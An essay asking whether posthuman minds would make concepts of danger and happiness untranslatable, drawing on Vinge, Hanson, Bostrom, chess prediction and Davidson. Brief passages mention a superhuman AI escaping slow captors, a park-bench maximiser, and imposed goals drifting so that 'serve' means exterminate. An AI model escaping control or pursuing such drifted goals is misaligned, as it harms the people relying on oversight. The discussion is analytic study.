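# Would a Singularity make human ideas of danger, happiness and narrative tension unrecognisable?

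## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

The technological Singularity is a supposed point in history at which minds greater than human begin to drive progress and people's current models of the future stop working. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, coined the term in 1982. Most writing about the Singularity deals with whether it will happen and whether humanity would survive it. Some science fiction writers have a narrower worry that nobody could tell a story about life afterwards, because danger, happiness and sadness would no longer mean anything a reader today could recognise.

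The novelist Cory Doctorow briefly describes this worry at the start of *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil in the June 2005 issue of *Asimov's Science Fiction*. He compares the Singularity to a black hole, from which no information can escape. It will form, he writes, when human intelligence can run on computers and its speed and scope begin to grow with the power of microprocessors. Science fiction writers therefore "occasionally mutter about how hard it is to tell a story" set after it, because being human will have changed so much that "what it means to be in danger, or happy, or sad", and everything else that gives a good story its tension, will be unrecognisable to anyone from before.

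He attributes this claim to other writers, who "mutter" it, and does not vouch for it. In his next paragraph he calls the idea "a neat conceit to write around". He had used it a couple of times, usually in stories written with the British novelist Charles Stross, and he says that those stories have about as much to do with futurism as romance novels do with love. He also admits that he doesn't know whether the Singularity is a technical belief or a spiritual one. Because he reports the claim second-hand and doesn't defend it, anyone who wants to test it has to supply most of the argument.

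Doctorow's lines combine two inferences. The first is that if what people are changes, what danger and happiness mean will change too. The second is that stories will then fail. Either inference could be wrong even if the other is right. A being with a very different body and lifespan might still be afraid of losing things. And readers can often follow a plot about fears they do not share, as modern readers do with the honour codes in old epics.

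Two years later, in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*, Doctorow (2007) argued more generally that a fictional future is always a creation of the present, because the author's biases get into it, as when Orwell turned 1948 into *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If that is right, a story we can understand about life after the Singularity is poor evidence that we could understand that life, since the author may have added the parts that make sense to us. It also makes the writers' trouble look less special, because nobody has ever written from the future, with or without a Singularity.

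### Vinge and the opaque wall

Vinge ran into the problem as a writer well before he had a name for it. In an introduction on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that in 1962, as a senior in high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. The background included experiments on chimpanzees. He described the plot to his younger sister, who told him that apart from the chimpanzee it sounded pretty dull. So he put off the important story, the one with a human hero, planning to write it once he was famous. He wrote about the chimpanzee instead, and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought that story, "Bookworm, Run!"

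Norman, the chimpanzee in the story, has the United States government's secret files in his head. On the first page he is cringing in his room because the humans know what he has done and will kill him if they catch him. He packs his favourite books and runs. Any reader can understand this danger, presumably because the amplifier has raised Norman's intelligence only to about the reader's own level.

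The wiki entry *Vinge law* quotes Vinge's account from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. He never wrote the important story, the human version, but he did once try something similar, and Campbell's letter of rejection began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge says he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself pitched over an abyss. He concluded that a writer should keep supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added one option that Campbell had not mentioned, which was to wait until the superman is senile.

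Judging by the two sentences that Vinge preserves, Campbell meant that a writer cannot work out what someone much cleverer would think of, and so cannot put it on the page. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, later turned this into a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Neither version is about danger or happiness ceasing to make sense. The same entry reports the novelist Larry Niven's observation that an author can spend months on a puzzle and have the character solve it in seconds, so a faster mind is much easier to fake than a better one.

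Vinge first used the word "Singularity" in 1982, on a panel at a conference on artificial intelligence, and first put it in print in a short column for *Omni* in January 1983. In the column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that the idea already "haunts a number of science-fiction writers" because it rules out realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. He said that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead would need to put a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

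Vinge gave the full statement ten years later, in a talk at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the event as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It lists four ways this could happen: computers wake up, computer networks and their users wake up together, interfaces become so intimate that person and machine count as one greater mind, or biology improves the human intellect.

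Vinge expects a break from the usual progress because he thinks minds much faster than ours could take over trial and error. Other animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world itself. Humans can run what-ifs in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thinks minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave the human past as far behind as humans have left the lower animals. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of a coming "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge distinguishes that idea from his own, since von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress going very fast. Vinge considers greater-than-human intelligence essential to the Singularity, and thinks that without it we would get only a glut of technical riches.

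Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep to what technology might really do, were perhaps the first to feel the effect. Vinge says that more and more of them sensed "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wilder fantasies millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. A galactic empire might once have seemed to require posthumans, beings descended from us or built by us whose capacities far exceed any present human's. By 1993, Vinge thought that even an empire of a few planets would require them.

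How much we can foresee beyond the Singularity depends on what kind of superhuman mind it brings. Vinge describes two kinds, and this distinction is the one that matters most for stories. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs faster. Vinge introduces it while asking whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He argues that if you were held prisoner in your own home by captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, you would surely find a way out within some years of your own time. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind better than ours in kind. Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what that would be like, but he asks whether a dog with an enormously accelerated mind would gain even one human insight from a thousand years of being a dog. He plainly expects the answer no, and he thinks our best guesses about the world after the Singularity will come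 from thinking about the strong kind. He suggests that strongly superhuman minds could communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and let their self-awareness grow or shrink to suit the problem.

Weak superhumanity barely supports the worry about stories, since Vinge illustrates it with a prison break, a very traditional plot. The worry therefore depends on strong superhumanity, and Doctorow doesn't make clear which kind he means. He describes human intelligence moving on to computers and speeding up, which sounds mostly like a fast human, but he also mentions an increase in "scope", which might cover a good deal.

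The fast dog also supports less than it first seems to. The comparison illustrates a gap in insight, since the dog would never arrive at calculus, but it does not settle whether such a gap also brings a gap in what counts as good or bad for somebody. If anything, dogs suggest that it need not, because they fear and enjoy things, people recognise both without much trouble, and a dog will often pick up on its owner's alarm with no idea what the alarm is about.

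Vinge, writing in 1993, also never says that danger or sadness would lose its meaning, as Doctorow's mutterers claim. He still uses ordinary evaluative words for life after the Singularity. The posthuman era might be "pretty bad", humans who chose to stay as they were might hope for benign treatment, and much of what we value, by which he means knowledge, memory and thought, "need never be lost". Near the end he does say that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, but he immediately adds that some notions of ethics would still apply.

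Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030, which leaves about four years. In a later interview, Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, he stood by those dates but added that it might not happen at all. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that its defenders have not made their case. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that they would then improve themselves faster and faster until they were far beyond us. One reason he gives is that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, and only enormous spending kept chips improving on schedule. He also argues that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process, that physical limits get in the way, and that exponential growth in computing power has tended to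 produce only linear gains in things like chess and weather prediction. His figures stop in 2022, which is a weakness in a field that moves this quickly. They also mainly concern how fast machines improve, and minds better than ours in kind would raise the same question about stories even if they took three centuries to arrive.

### Four things that "unrecognisable" could mean

Danger, happiness and sadness are evaluative concepts: they mark something as good or bad. Philosophers call such a concept thin if it only evaluates, like "good" or "ought", and thick if it also describes, like "dangerous". Someone who calls a frozen pond dangerous is saying that the ice may break and a person may drown, and that this is a reason to keep off it. The concept applies only when someone has something to lose and there is some chance that an event will take it away. Narrative tension, the pull of a story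 whose outcome matters and is uncertain, depends on much the same conditions.

New dangers do not necessarily require a new concept of danger. A medieval farmer would not know to stay away from a fallen power line, but he could easily understand a warning about it using the concept he already had. If the writers meant only that posthumans will have unfamiliar things to worry about, the claim would be uncontroversial, and science fiction has always relied on it. They must mean something stronger, and there are at least four possible interpretations.

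Posthumans might be *unpredictable*, in that we cannot foresee what they will do. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict her opponent's moves. If she could, she would play that well herself; *Vinge law* makes this point about the chess computer Deep Blue. But she knows that her opponent is trying to checkmate her, and she can tell when her king is in trouble. Campbell's letter concerns this kind of unpredictability. It gives an author good reason to despair of writing the superman's clever plan, but doesn't show that the superman has nothing to fear.

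Their experience might be *unimaginable*, meaning that we could not know what it is like. A man born without a sense of smell will never know what fresh bread smells like, but he can still recognise the smell as a pleasure because he sees people cross the road for it. He could also write a decent story about a baker who loses the sense.

Or the concepts might be *inapplicable*, meaning that we understand them but nothing in posthuman lives falls under them. Smallpox no longer infects anyone, but people still know what the word means, and a reader of an old novel understands why the family in it is terrified. If posthumans could not die or lose anything they cared about, "danger" might likewise apply to nothing in their lives. Stories about them might then be dull, and we would understand why.

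Last, posthuman evaluative concepts might be *untranslatable*, meaning that no explanation, however long, could express them in ours. This is a much stronger condition than people usually mean when they call a foreign word untranslatable, since a paragraph of English can generally explain the word. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge says that Mark Twain, brought forward to the present, would come up to speed in a day or two, whereas no explanation would help a goldfish.

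Vinge moves between these claims without saying so. In *True Names and Other Dangers* his point is about prediction, since Twain could have foreseen television and a dog could not. His goldfish comparison is about explanation. He told *Reason* that events after the Singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", which combines several claims, because a flatworm could not predict an opera, know what hearing one is like, or understand an explanation of one. The images are so vivid that readers can easily draw a conclusion about meaning from an argument about prediction. A record of failed forecasts would support unpredictability, but only a concept that defeated every attempt to explain it would support untranslatability.

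## If we cannot predict a greater mind, can we still know what it values?

In 1998, critics challenged Vinge's claim of unpredictability. The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. They included three science fiction novelists (Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Michael Nielsen, the futurist Anders Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Hanson. Vinge answered them all. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped technology would lift the limits on human life.

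Vinge was used to people doubting that a machine could ever match a human mind, but he noticed that this group objected more often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom pointed out that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things: verticality (technical progress becoming extremely fast), superintelligence (the arrival of minds greater than human) and unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but it was unclear whether all three were part of the definition. If progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but people could still predict what came next, would that be a Singularity? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, though one worth settling. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later counted nine meanings of the term, including the prediction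 horizon, and credited Bostrom with first noticing the main groups. None of the nine involves danger or happiness losing its meaning.

Bostrom doubted unpredictability even assuming the other two claims were true. He took it to mean that nobody could know what the world would be like after the Singularity, which is a stronger claim than that we know little about it. He argued that anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they could not anticipate how their actions would affect the world after it.

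This suggests that few people really believe the claim. Vinge apparently did not, because he told Hanson that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death". The claim could still be true, since we might live in a world where steering is hopeless.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would probably send out a wave of colonisation in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He added that if there were several competing agents, economic reasoning should explain part of what they did. Yudkowsky doubted the second prediction. He argued that our expectations about the world rest on evolution, everyday physics and game theory, and that none of these would survive. Goals might not conflict, resources might not be scarce, or there might be only one agent.

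In his most ambitious argument, Bostrom reasoned that people should be able to influence what the first superintelligences want, because people will build them or become them. With very advanced technology, these minds could then reshape the world to fit what they want. To forecast that world, Bostrom proposed listing the values that many of the most influential people will probably hold when the first superintelligence appears, then asking, for each value, which state of the world would contain the most of it. He called such a state an attractor, and predicted that the world would probably settle into one of them. Under this "track hypothesis", once history starts towards an attractor, it continues until it gets there.

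A mind's final goal need not be one that anybody admires. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into park benches. He found it hard to see why anyone would build such a thing, but its goal is easy to understand. Although that goal is about as far from human goals as possible, anyone can tell that a fire in the bench factory would be a setback.

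The argument depends on the builders' values getting into the machine and staying there. Bostrom allowed that the builders might make a serious mistake, but he thought that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values by itself. Yudkowsky was less confident about goals that people impose in words, because the words might come to mean something else to the machine. An instruction to "serve humans" would not protect us if "humans" could mean robots, or "serve" could mean exterminate. This is a good reason to worry about control, but a weaker reason to think that we would fail to recognise the result, since extermination is a familiar idea.

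Bostrom added that we might know which value would win and still know little about the future. If that value were pleasure, we might be unable to compute what a universe with the most possible pleasure would look like, or to imagine how such "hyper-blissful" experiences would feel. He accepted that posthumans could in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he thought that ordinary humans could still usefully predict much of how posthumans behave and think.

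A novelist would be like the man with no sense of smell. She could not write a scene from inside one of those experiences, but she could report that everyone having them was happier than any human had ever been, and her readers would understand.

Prediction also comes in degrees. Nielsen observed that calling an event predictable only means that we think some outcomes are more likely than others. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but it was a very good bet. Nielsen thought physics would still rule some things out after a Singularity, very probably including signals that travel faster than light. He was much less sure that anyone could forecast social, political and economic institutions, which people already predict badly.

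On the mailing list, Hal Finney used insects to make a more modest argument for prediction. A butterfly does not understand people, but it treats them as large animals that may be a threat, and this serves it well. Humans might likewise get a few things right about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. This supports the case for prediction, but the butterfly succeeds without knowing what people value, so similar success would not show that we could recognise a posthuman's happiness.

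### Vinge's revised claim

Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" cut discussion short. He borrowed a remark from Sandberg, who had written that many conversations end with the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity, much as a believer might end one with "It is the Will of God". Sandberg was describing people who expect humans to become something completely different and unknowable, and he listed the prediction horizon as a separate idea, but Hanson applied the remark to Vinge. He said that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what came after the Singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. He did not think Vinge really believed in the opaque wall, since Vinge admitted that he liked to think about what lay behind it.

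Vinge conceded a good deal, reducing his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in some general way. He also said that a more level-headed picture of superhumans had become more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with a vast amount going on below it, which would make the superhuman a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

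The revised claim is much weaker than the one the science fiction writers need. Vinge expects progress to be "less understandable", which is a matter of degree. Someone who cannot follow how a new drug works can still see that the patient was ill and is now better. Vinge attached to his reply a scenario from 1996, jokingly labelled one "possible flavor of unknowability", in which minds of many sizes merge and divide. As in his 1993 talk, he describes such a world in ordinary evaluative words, as frightening because it undermines the idea of a lasting self, but not necessarily cruel.

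On 7 September Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that it was hard to object much to the new wording. He said most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of progress might produce a world that we now find very difficult to envision, and that the radical part of Vinge's view was that a few years might be enough. Vinge answered that his two points left the form of the post-human world entirely open. Hanson then gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle", and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

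On 19 September Vinge also agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the Singularity more as a horizon, and might adjust to the change easily. So how strange the future looks depends partly on who is looking. He still kept the word "singularity", because he expected a change about as large as the one from a chimpanzee to a human, and he doubted that the person would be the same one afterwards. He pointed out that a child was once an embryo, but it seems odd to call her an enhanced embryo. If he is right, a posthuman might understand her own joys perfectly well but be unable to explain them to us.

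### Chess, where we know the goal

It is quite possible to be ignorant of what a stronger mind will do and confident about how things will end. Chess players have numbers for this. Under the Elo rating system, the gap between two players' ratings gives the score that the stronger one can expect, counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If the gap is d points, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

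For equal players, d is 0 and E is one half. A gap of 400 points gives an E of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. At 800 points the exponent is −2 and E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the stronger player can expect about 99 points from a hundred games. His opponent still cannot predict his moves, but she can predict the result far better than she could against an equal.

When asked in 1998 what life would be like after the Singularity, Yudkowsky answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He later explained, in *Belief in Intelligence*, how much we can know about a mind whose actions we cannot predict. If he had to guess Garry Kasparov's next move, and then a weaker grandmaster's move in the same position, he would guess the same move for both, because he could only pick the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only how he expects the game to end.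 He can hold that belief because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city may not know which way the friend will turn at any junction, but can still be sure of catching her flight.

A thought experiment in LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* separates the two kinds of knowledge. Suppose that at each turn you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Your predictions of the next move are the same for both, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A bizarre move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, the move probably exploits something you missed.

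Despite what Campbell said, an author who could never find Deep Blue's winning move can still write the game from the losing player's point of view. Her readers will know that a strange, quiet move means trouble.

Chess limits what a program can do, though. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. We have no such assurance about a greater mind acting in the wider world. Even the visitor on her way to the airport relies on more than her friend's wish to get her there on time. She also assumes that he does not want to drive along the pavement to save a few minutes, which is a fact about his other values. Someone who knew only one goal of a superhuman mind might correctly predict that the mind would reach it, but have no idea what would happen to everything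 else.

The chess argument also assumes that we can say what the goal is. Checkmate has a short definition, and it is easy to check whether a position meets it. "Kasparov wins" is a prediction because it excludes some final positions. Without the definition, we could say only that "the stronger player will get whatever he wants", which fits every possible ending. The Elo formula doesn't solve this problem, because it needs game scores, and we can't score a game unless we can tell a win from a loss.

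Merely not knowing the goal is a smaller problem. A spectator who had never heard of chess could watch a few hundred games, notice that play stops when a king has no escape, and work out what the players are after. According to LessWrong, we could learn something even from a giant alien machine whose purpose we never discovered, since we might recognise its cables as an efficient way to carry power. Benford said something similar in 1998 about posthumans, who he thought would still have to protect their physical necessities, perhaps against envious humans. Vinge replied that they would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind, but they could lose that infrastructure too. So we could probably identify some dangers to almost any mind with work to do in the physical world, because we would know some of what it needed even if we did not know its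 goal.

Vinge touched on the harder case in his answer to Nielsen. He recalled having suggested that after the Singularity any "Human-statable goal" might be attainable, provided that one could objectively measure success, and that the next question would be "So, what do you do after that, Human?" He conceded that Nielsen had found some clear goals that would stay out of reach. But the phrase "Human-statable" allows for goals that humans cannot state, though it is not obvious that any exist. Such a goal would have to be one that we could neither define nor learn from examples. A good life would not qualify, because most people can recognise one when a friend is living it, even though nobody has defined it as precisely as checkmate. If a mind did have such a goal, we could not learn anything about that mind from Bostrom's argument or the chess argument, because both start from what the mind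 wants.

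## Are there concepts that no human could grasp?

A goal that people could neither define nor learn from examples would involve a concept no human could grasp. Vinge's main argument that posthumans would have such concepts was an analogy with goldfish, which cannot understand our explanations because they have nothing to build the ideas from.

In 1998, Hanson objected to Vinge that this analogy treats understanding as a ladder, on which no creature can make sense of anything much higher up. He thought that one mind's ability to understand another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all, and on how much it knows about minds in general. Humans can think abstractly, while goldfish apparently cannot. Hanson added that even some "really stupid" computer programs could take in almost anything that people explained in enough detail. He allowed that the most competitive new minds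 might be hard to understand without concepts that nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. He also pointed out that groups of people already understand things that no single member does.

This greatly weakens the analogy. We know of only one break of the kind Vinge had in mind, between animals without general language and humans with it, and a single case is a poor basis for predicting another. But it doesn't rule out another, and if we were missing something, we might be as unaware of it as a goldfish is of what it's missing.

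### Egan's notebook

The Australian science fiction writer Greg Egan, whose novels are full of minds that run as software, doubts that any concept is beyond human understanding. The philosopher Russell Blackford interviewed him in 2008 and posted the relevant passage on his blog as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Egan starts from Turing completeness, the principle that once a computer can perform a small set of basic operations, a programmer can make it do any calculation that another computer can, though it may be slower and need more storage. Egan says that his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, apart from responding to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something similar holds for minds. Aliens with a billion years' start would have plenty to tell us, but we could understand it with enough patience "and a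 very large notebook".

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers" and argues that a human can in principle understand any explanation that anyone else can give. If another mind understood something we did not merely because it was faster or had a better memory, we could make up the difference with computers. Deutsch thinks that to claim there is a further difference, which no such aid could make up, is to claim that part of the world has no explanation, and he regards this as much the same as believing in the supernatural.

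Egan says only that he suspects his conclusion is true, and Turing completeness alone can't support it, because Turing's result is about carrying out a calculation, not understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the ones that come in. His replies could pass for a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the conversation is about. Some philosophers answer that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself does not, and a person working through an alien's thoughts in Egan's notebook might be in the same position.

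The notebook would also have to be enormous. Someone who performed one step every second for a hundred years would complete about three billion steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in a few seconds. One reader of the interview argued that understanding something requires holding enough of it in mind at once, so a small working memory is a limit however long the notebook is. Another observed that the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, but Rybka plays about 400 Elo points better. So two minds with the same basic equipment could still differ greatly in what they can do with it.

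Egan could reply that people find shortcuts instead of understanding things one step at a time. Calculus took some of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century to work out, and schools now teach it to teenagers, largely because later mathematicians found better notation and definitions. But not everything is guaranteed to have a shortcut. Mathematicians can prove that most long strings of symbols have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. A random string is not much like a concept, though. People mostly value a concept because it makes many particular cases easier to handle, so a useful concept that was no shorter than a list of its cases would be rather odd.

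In *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009), the philosopher Terence Rajivan Edward describes a child who knows how to play chess and sees an adult resign a game. She asks why, and the adults tell her that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. They show her how on the board, but she still cannot follow. Further tests show that she can understand simple cases but will never understand complicated ones. She isn't missing a concept, because the explanation involves only kings, moves and other things she knows, but it is too complicated for her.

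Posthumans might often leave us in the child's position. They could have a word for some condition of their society that is untranslatable in practice, because a full account of when it applies might take longer than a human lifetime to read. But the child knows that the player who resigned was in trouble, and what kind of trouble. Similarly, if posthumans told us that the condition was a danger to them, we would understand something important even though we could not identify an instance ourselves. "Danger" is a thick concept, and its evaluative part can be short enough for us to grasp even when its descriptive part is far too long.

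### McGinn's closed minds and Nagel's nine-year-olds

Some philosophers think that there may be things we cannot grasp however much time and paper we have. In a 1989 article on the mind–body problem, Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp that thing. A rat's mind may be closed to things that a monkey's is open to, and he saw no reason to think that humans are open to everything. His example was the link between brain and consciousness. We learn about consciousness by looking inward, which never shows us neurons, and about the brain through our senses, which never show us an experience. McGinn concluded that we have no way to form a concept of whatever connects the two. He did not think the connection was miraculous, and a differently built mind might find it fairly simple.

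Deutsch would object that McGinn gives up too early, because scientists often form concepts of things that neither the senses nor introspection could show them, such as curved spacetime. But even if McGinn is right, anyone who has had toothache can use the concept of pain, though they would lack an explanation of how a brain produces it. Similarly, we might know that a posthuman was happy without ever being able to say what its happiness consists in.

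In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel argued that humans cannot know what it is like for a bat to find its way by echoes, because that experience can only be known from the bat's point of view. He inferred that there may be facts that no human language could ever express. This is mainly an argument that we cannot imagine some experiences. It tells us less about what bats want, and a zoologist who watches a bat chase a moth and swerve away from an owl can tell that it is hunting one and avoiding the other. Even physics may depend on the senses more than it seems to. McGinn, in *Concepts of the Physical World*, argues that formal logic and general rationality are not enough to form a conception of the physical world, and that we also need perception. If so, beings with very different senses might have quite a different physics, though they would presumably still detect some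 of the same events, such as an object hitting them.

Nagel has a better answer to Hanson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He considers people whose mental age stays at nine for life. As Edward reports the argument, there are truths these people cannot grasp, for example in mathematics, because they can neither form the concepts themselves nor be taught them. We can imagine beings as far above Nagel as he is above these people, so there could well be truths that we cannot grasp either. A review in The New York Review of Books compares us to a dog faced with calculus, and suggests that a more advanced physics might require concepts we are unable to form. Nagel's example is much more useful here than the dog because people with a mental age of nine can speak, count, generalise and ask what a word means. They are well past the threshold that Hanson says goldfish never reached, and there are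 still concepts they cannot form.

The same example poses a problem for the science fiction writers. A nine-year-old may never grasp differential equations, but she knows what it is to be in danger, or happy, or sad. She can also follow a story about an adult whose work she does not understand. If posthumans are to us as we are to her, we should expect not to understand much of what they know, but the example gives us no particular reason to think we couldn't understand their fears.

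### Davidson on translation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought the idea of a mind with radically different concepts was much harder to make sense of than it seems. People often say that different cultures or periods have different "conceptual schemes", meaning systems of concepts for organising experience. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), Davidson noted that they tend to support this claim by explaining the foreign scheme in English. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, claimed that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics too alien to line up with ours, and then used English to convey what Hopi sentences say.

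Davidson begins by linking conceptual schemes to languages. If two people can translate everything they say into each other's languages, they share a scheme, even if one speaks English and the other Finnish. So if a scheme were wholly different from ours, we could not translate any significant part of its language. He then asks what could show us that it was a language at all. Davidson believes that nothing could, because any evidence that we cannot interpret some activity is also evidence that it is not speech, but he thinks this claim needs an argument.

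Davidson first argues that a person who asserts something must have quite particular beliefs and intentions, including the intention to be taken as believing what she says. We could hardly credit anyone with such detailed beliefs unless we could translate her words. He then considers whether we might identify a language without translating it, by its relation to the world or to experience. If a language *organises* the world, its speakers must be dealing with separate things, just as organising a closet means arranging the things in it. If we can tell which things a speaker is arranging, we already have the beginnings of a translation.

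Or perhaps a language is whatever *fits* the evidence. Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. On this proposal, then, an alien scheme would be one that is "largely true but not translatable". This would help only if we understood what it is for a sentence to be true independently of what the sentence means in a language we know. Davidson thinks we do not, and he relies here on a condition from the logician Alfred Tarski. A satisfactory theory of truth for a language must yield, for every sentence s in it, a statement of the form

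s is true if and only if p

where p is a translation of s into our own language. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. For an untranslatable language we could never fill in p. So Davidson concludes that there is little hope of recognising an alien scheme by its truth.

Davidson doubts that an interpreter would get us around this. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated that statement correctly.

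That leaves languages that we can translate in part. Here Davidson relies on the principle of charity, the policy of assuming that a speaker is right about most things. Suppose you and a friend see a ketch, a kind of two-masted boat, sail past, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken it for a yawl, which is rigged slightly differently. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can choose between these explanations only because you assume that he sees a boat, that it is moving, and a great many other things. With a complete stranger, we know neither what the words mean nor what the speaker believes, and we can't work out one without assuming something about the other. So we have to begin by assuming broad agreement. Davidson says that charity is "forced on us", and that we could never be in a position to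 judge that others had concepts radically different from our own.

The principle of charity is a problem for anyone who says that posthumans will have an unrecognisable concept of danger. Suppose they have a word, "vrill", which a linguist translates as "danger". If she then found that they said it cheerfully about things that could not hurt them, and approached those things, she would decide that "vrill" does not mean danger long before she decided that they had a bizarre idea of danger. If they instead said it about whatever threatened the things they cared for, and took precautions, she would keep her translation, and the concept would be recognisable. It is hard to see what they could do that would justify calling a concept both danger and unrecognisable. The writers could still say that posthumans have no concept of danger and have many concepts for which we have no words.

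According to Edward, Nagel accuses Davidson of a form of idealism, the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. A philosopher among the permanent nine-year-olds might use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that no language could state truths that hers could not, and she would be wrong. Edward replies that Nagel only explains why his own view is intuitive and doesn't address Davidson's reasons. He also thinks the charge of idealism fails. Davidson says that no other language could state a truth that ours cannot, but the example of the child watching the chess game shows that we might not be able to understand a truth even if it can be stated in our concepts.

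Other objections do not depend on Nagel. In *Esquemas y rudimentos*, Manuel Hernández Iglesias argues that Davidson's principle of translatability conflicts with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. He thinks Davidson's programme would be more coherent without the principle, though he does not want to rescue conceptual schemes. For example, a small child has some language, but nobody could translate a lecture on tax law into it.

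Posthumans who descended from us would also be a harder case for Davidson than the Plutonians. Suppose a friend improves her mind a little every year and explains her new ideas to us, and for thirty years we check what she says and find that it makes sense. In the thirty-first year she tells us she has an idea that she can discuss with others like her but cannot get across to us. We have no special reason to doubt that she is still talking, or that we understand her when she says this. So we could have decent evidence that somebody had a concept we could not share. But we would have to understand most of what she said to believe her about the rest, so this would be evidence of only a partial failure of understanding, and she could presumably still tell us whether the idea was good news.

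Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Just before this, he describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a country with entirely strange traditions and still does not understand its people. His worry is that, even with a common language, we need to share enough of a life with someone to know why they say what they say. A posthuman might speak excellent English and be just as hard to understand. But travellers often do come to understand the people around them after a few years, and the lion is a poor example of a creature with mysterious interests, since it would be easy enough to understand one who said he was hungry.

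### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

These arguments mostly rely on imagined minds, but DeepMind's program AlphaZero provides a small real case. It learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and it plays better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study, found that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from the activity inside its neural network. This is some evidence that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts when they face the same problem.

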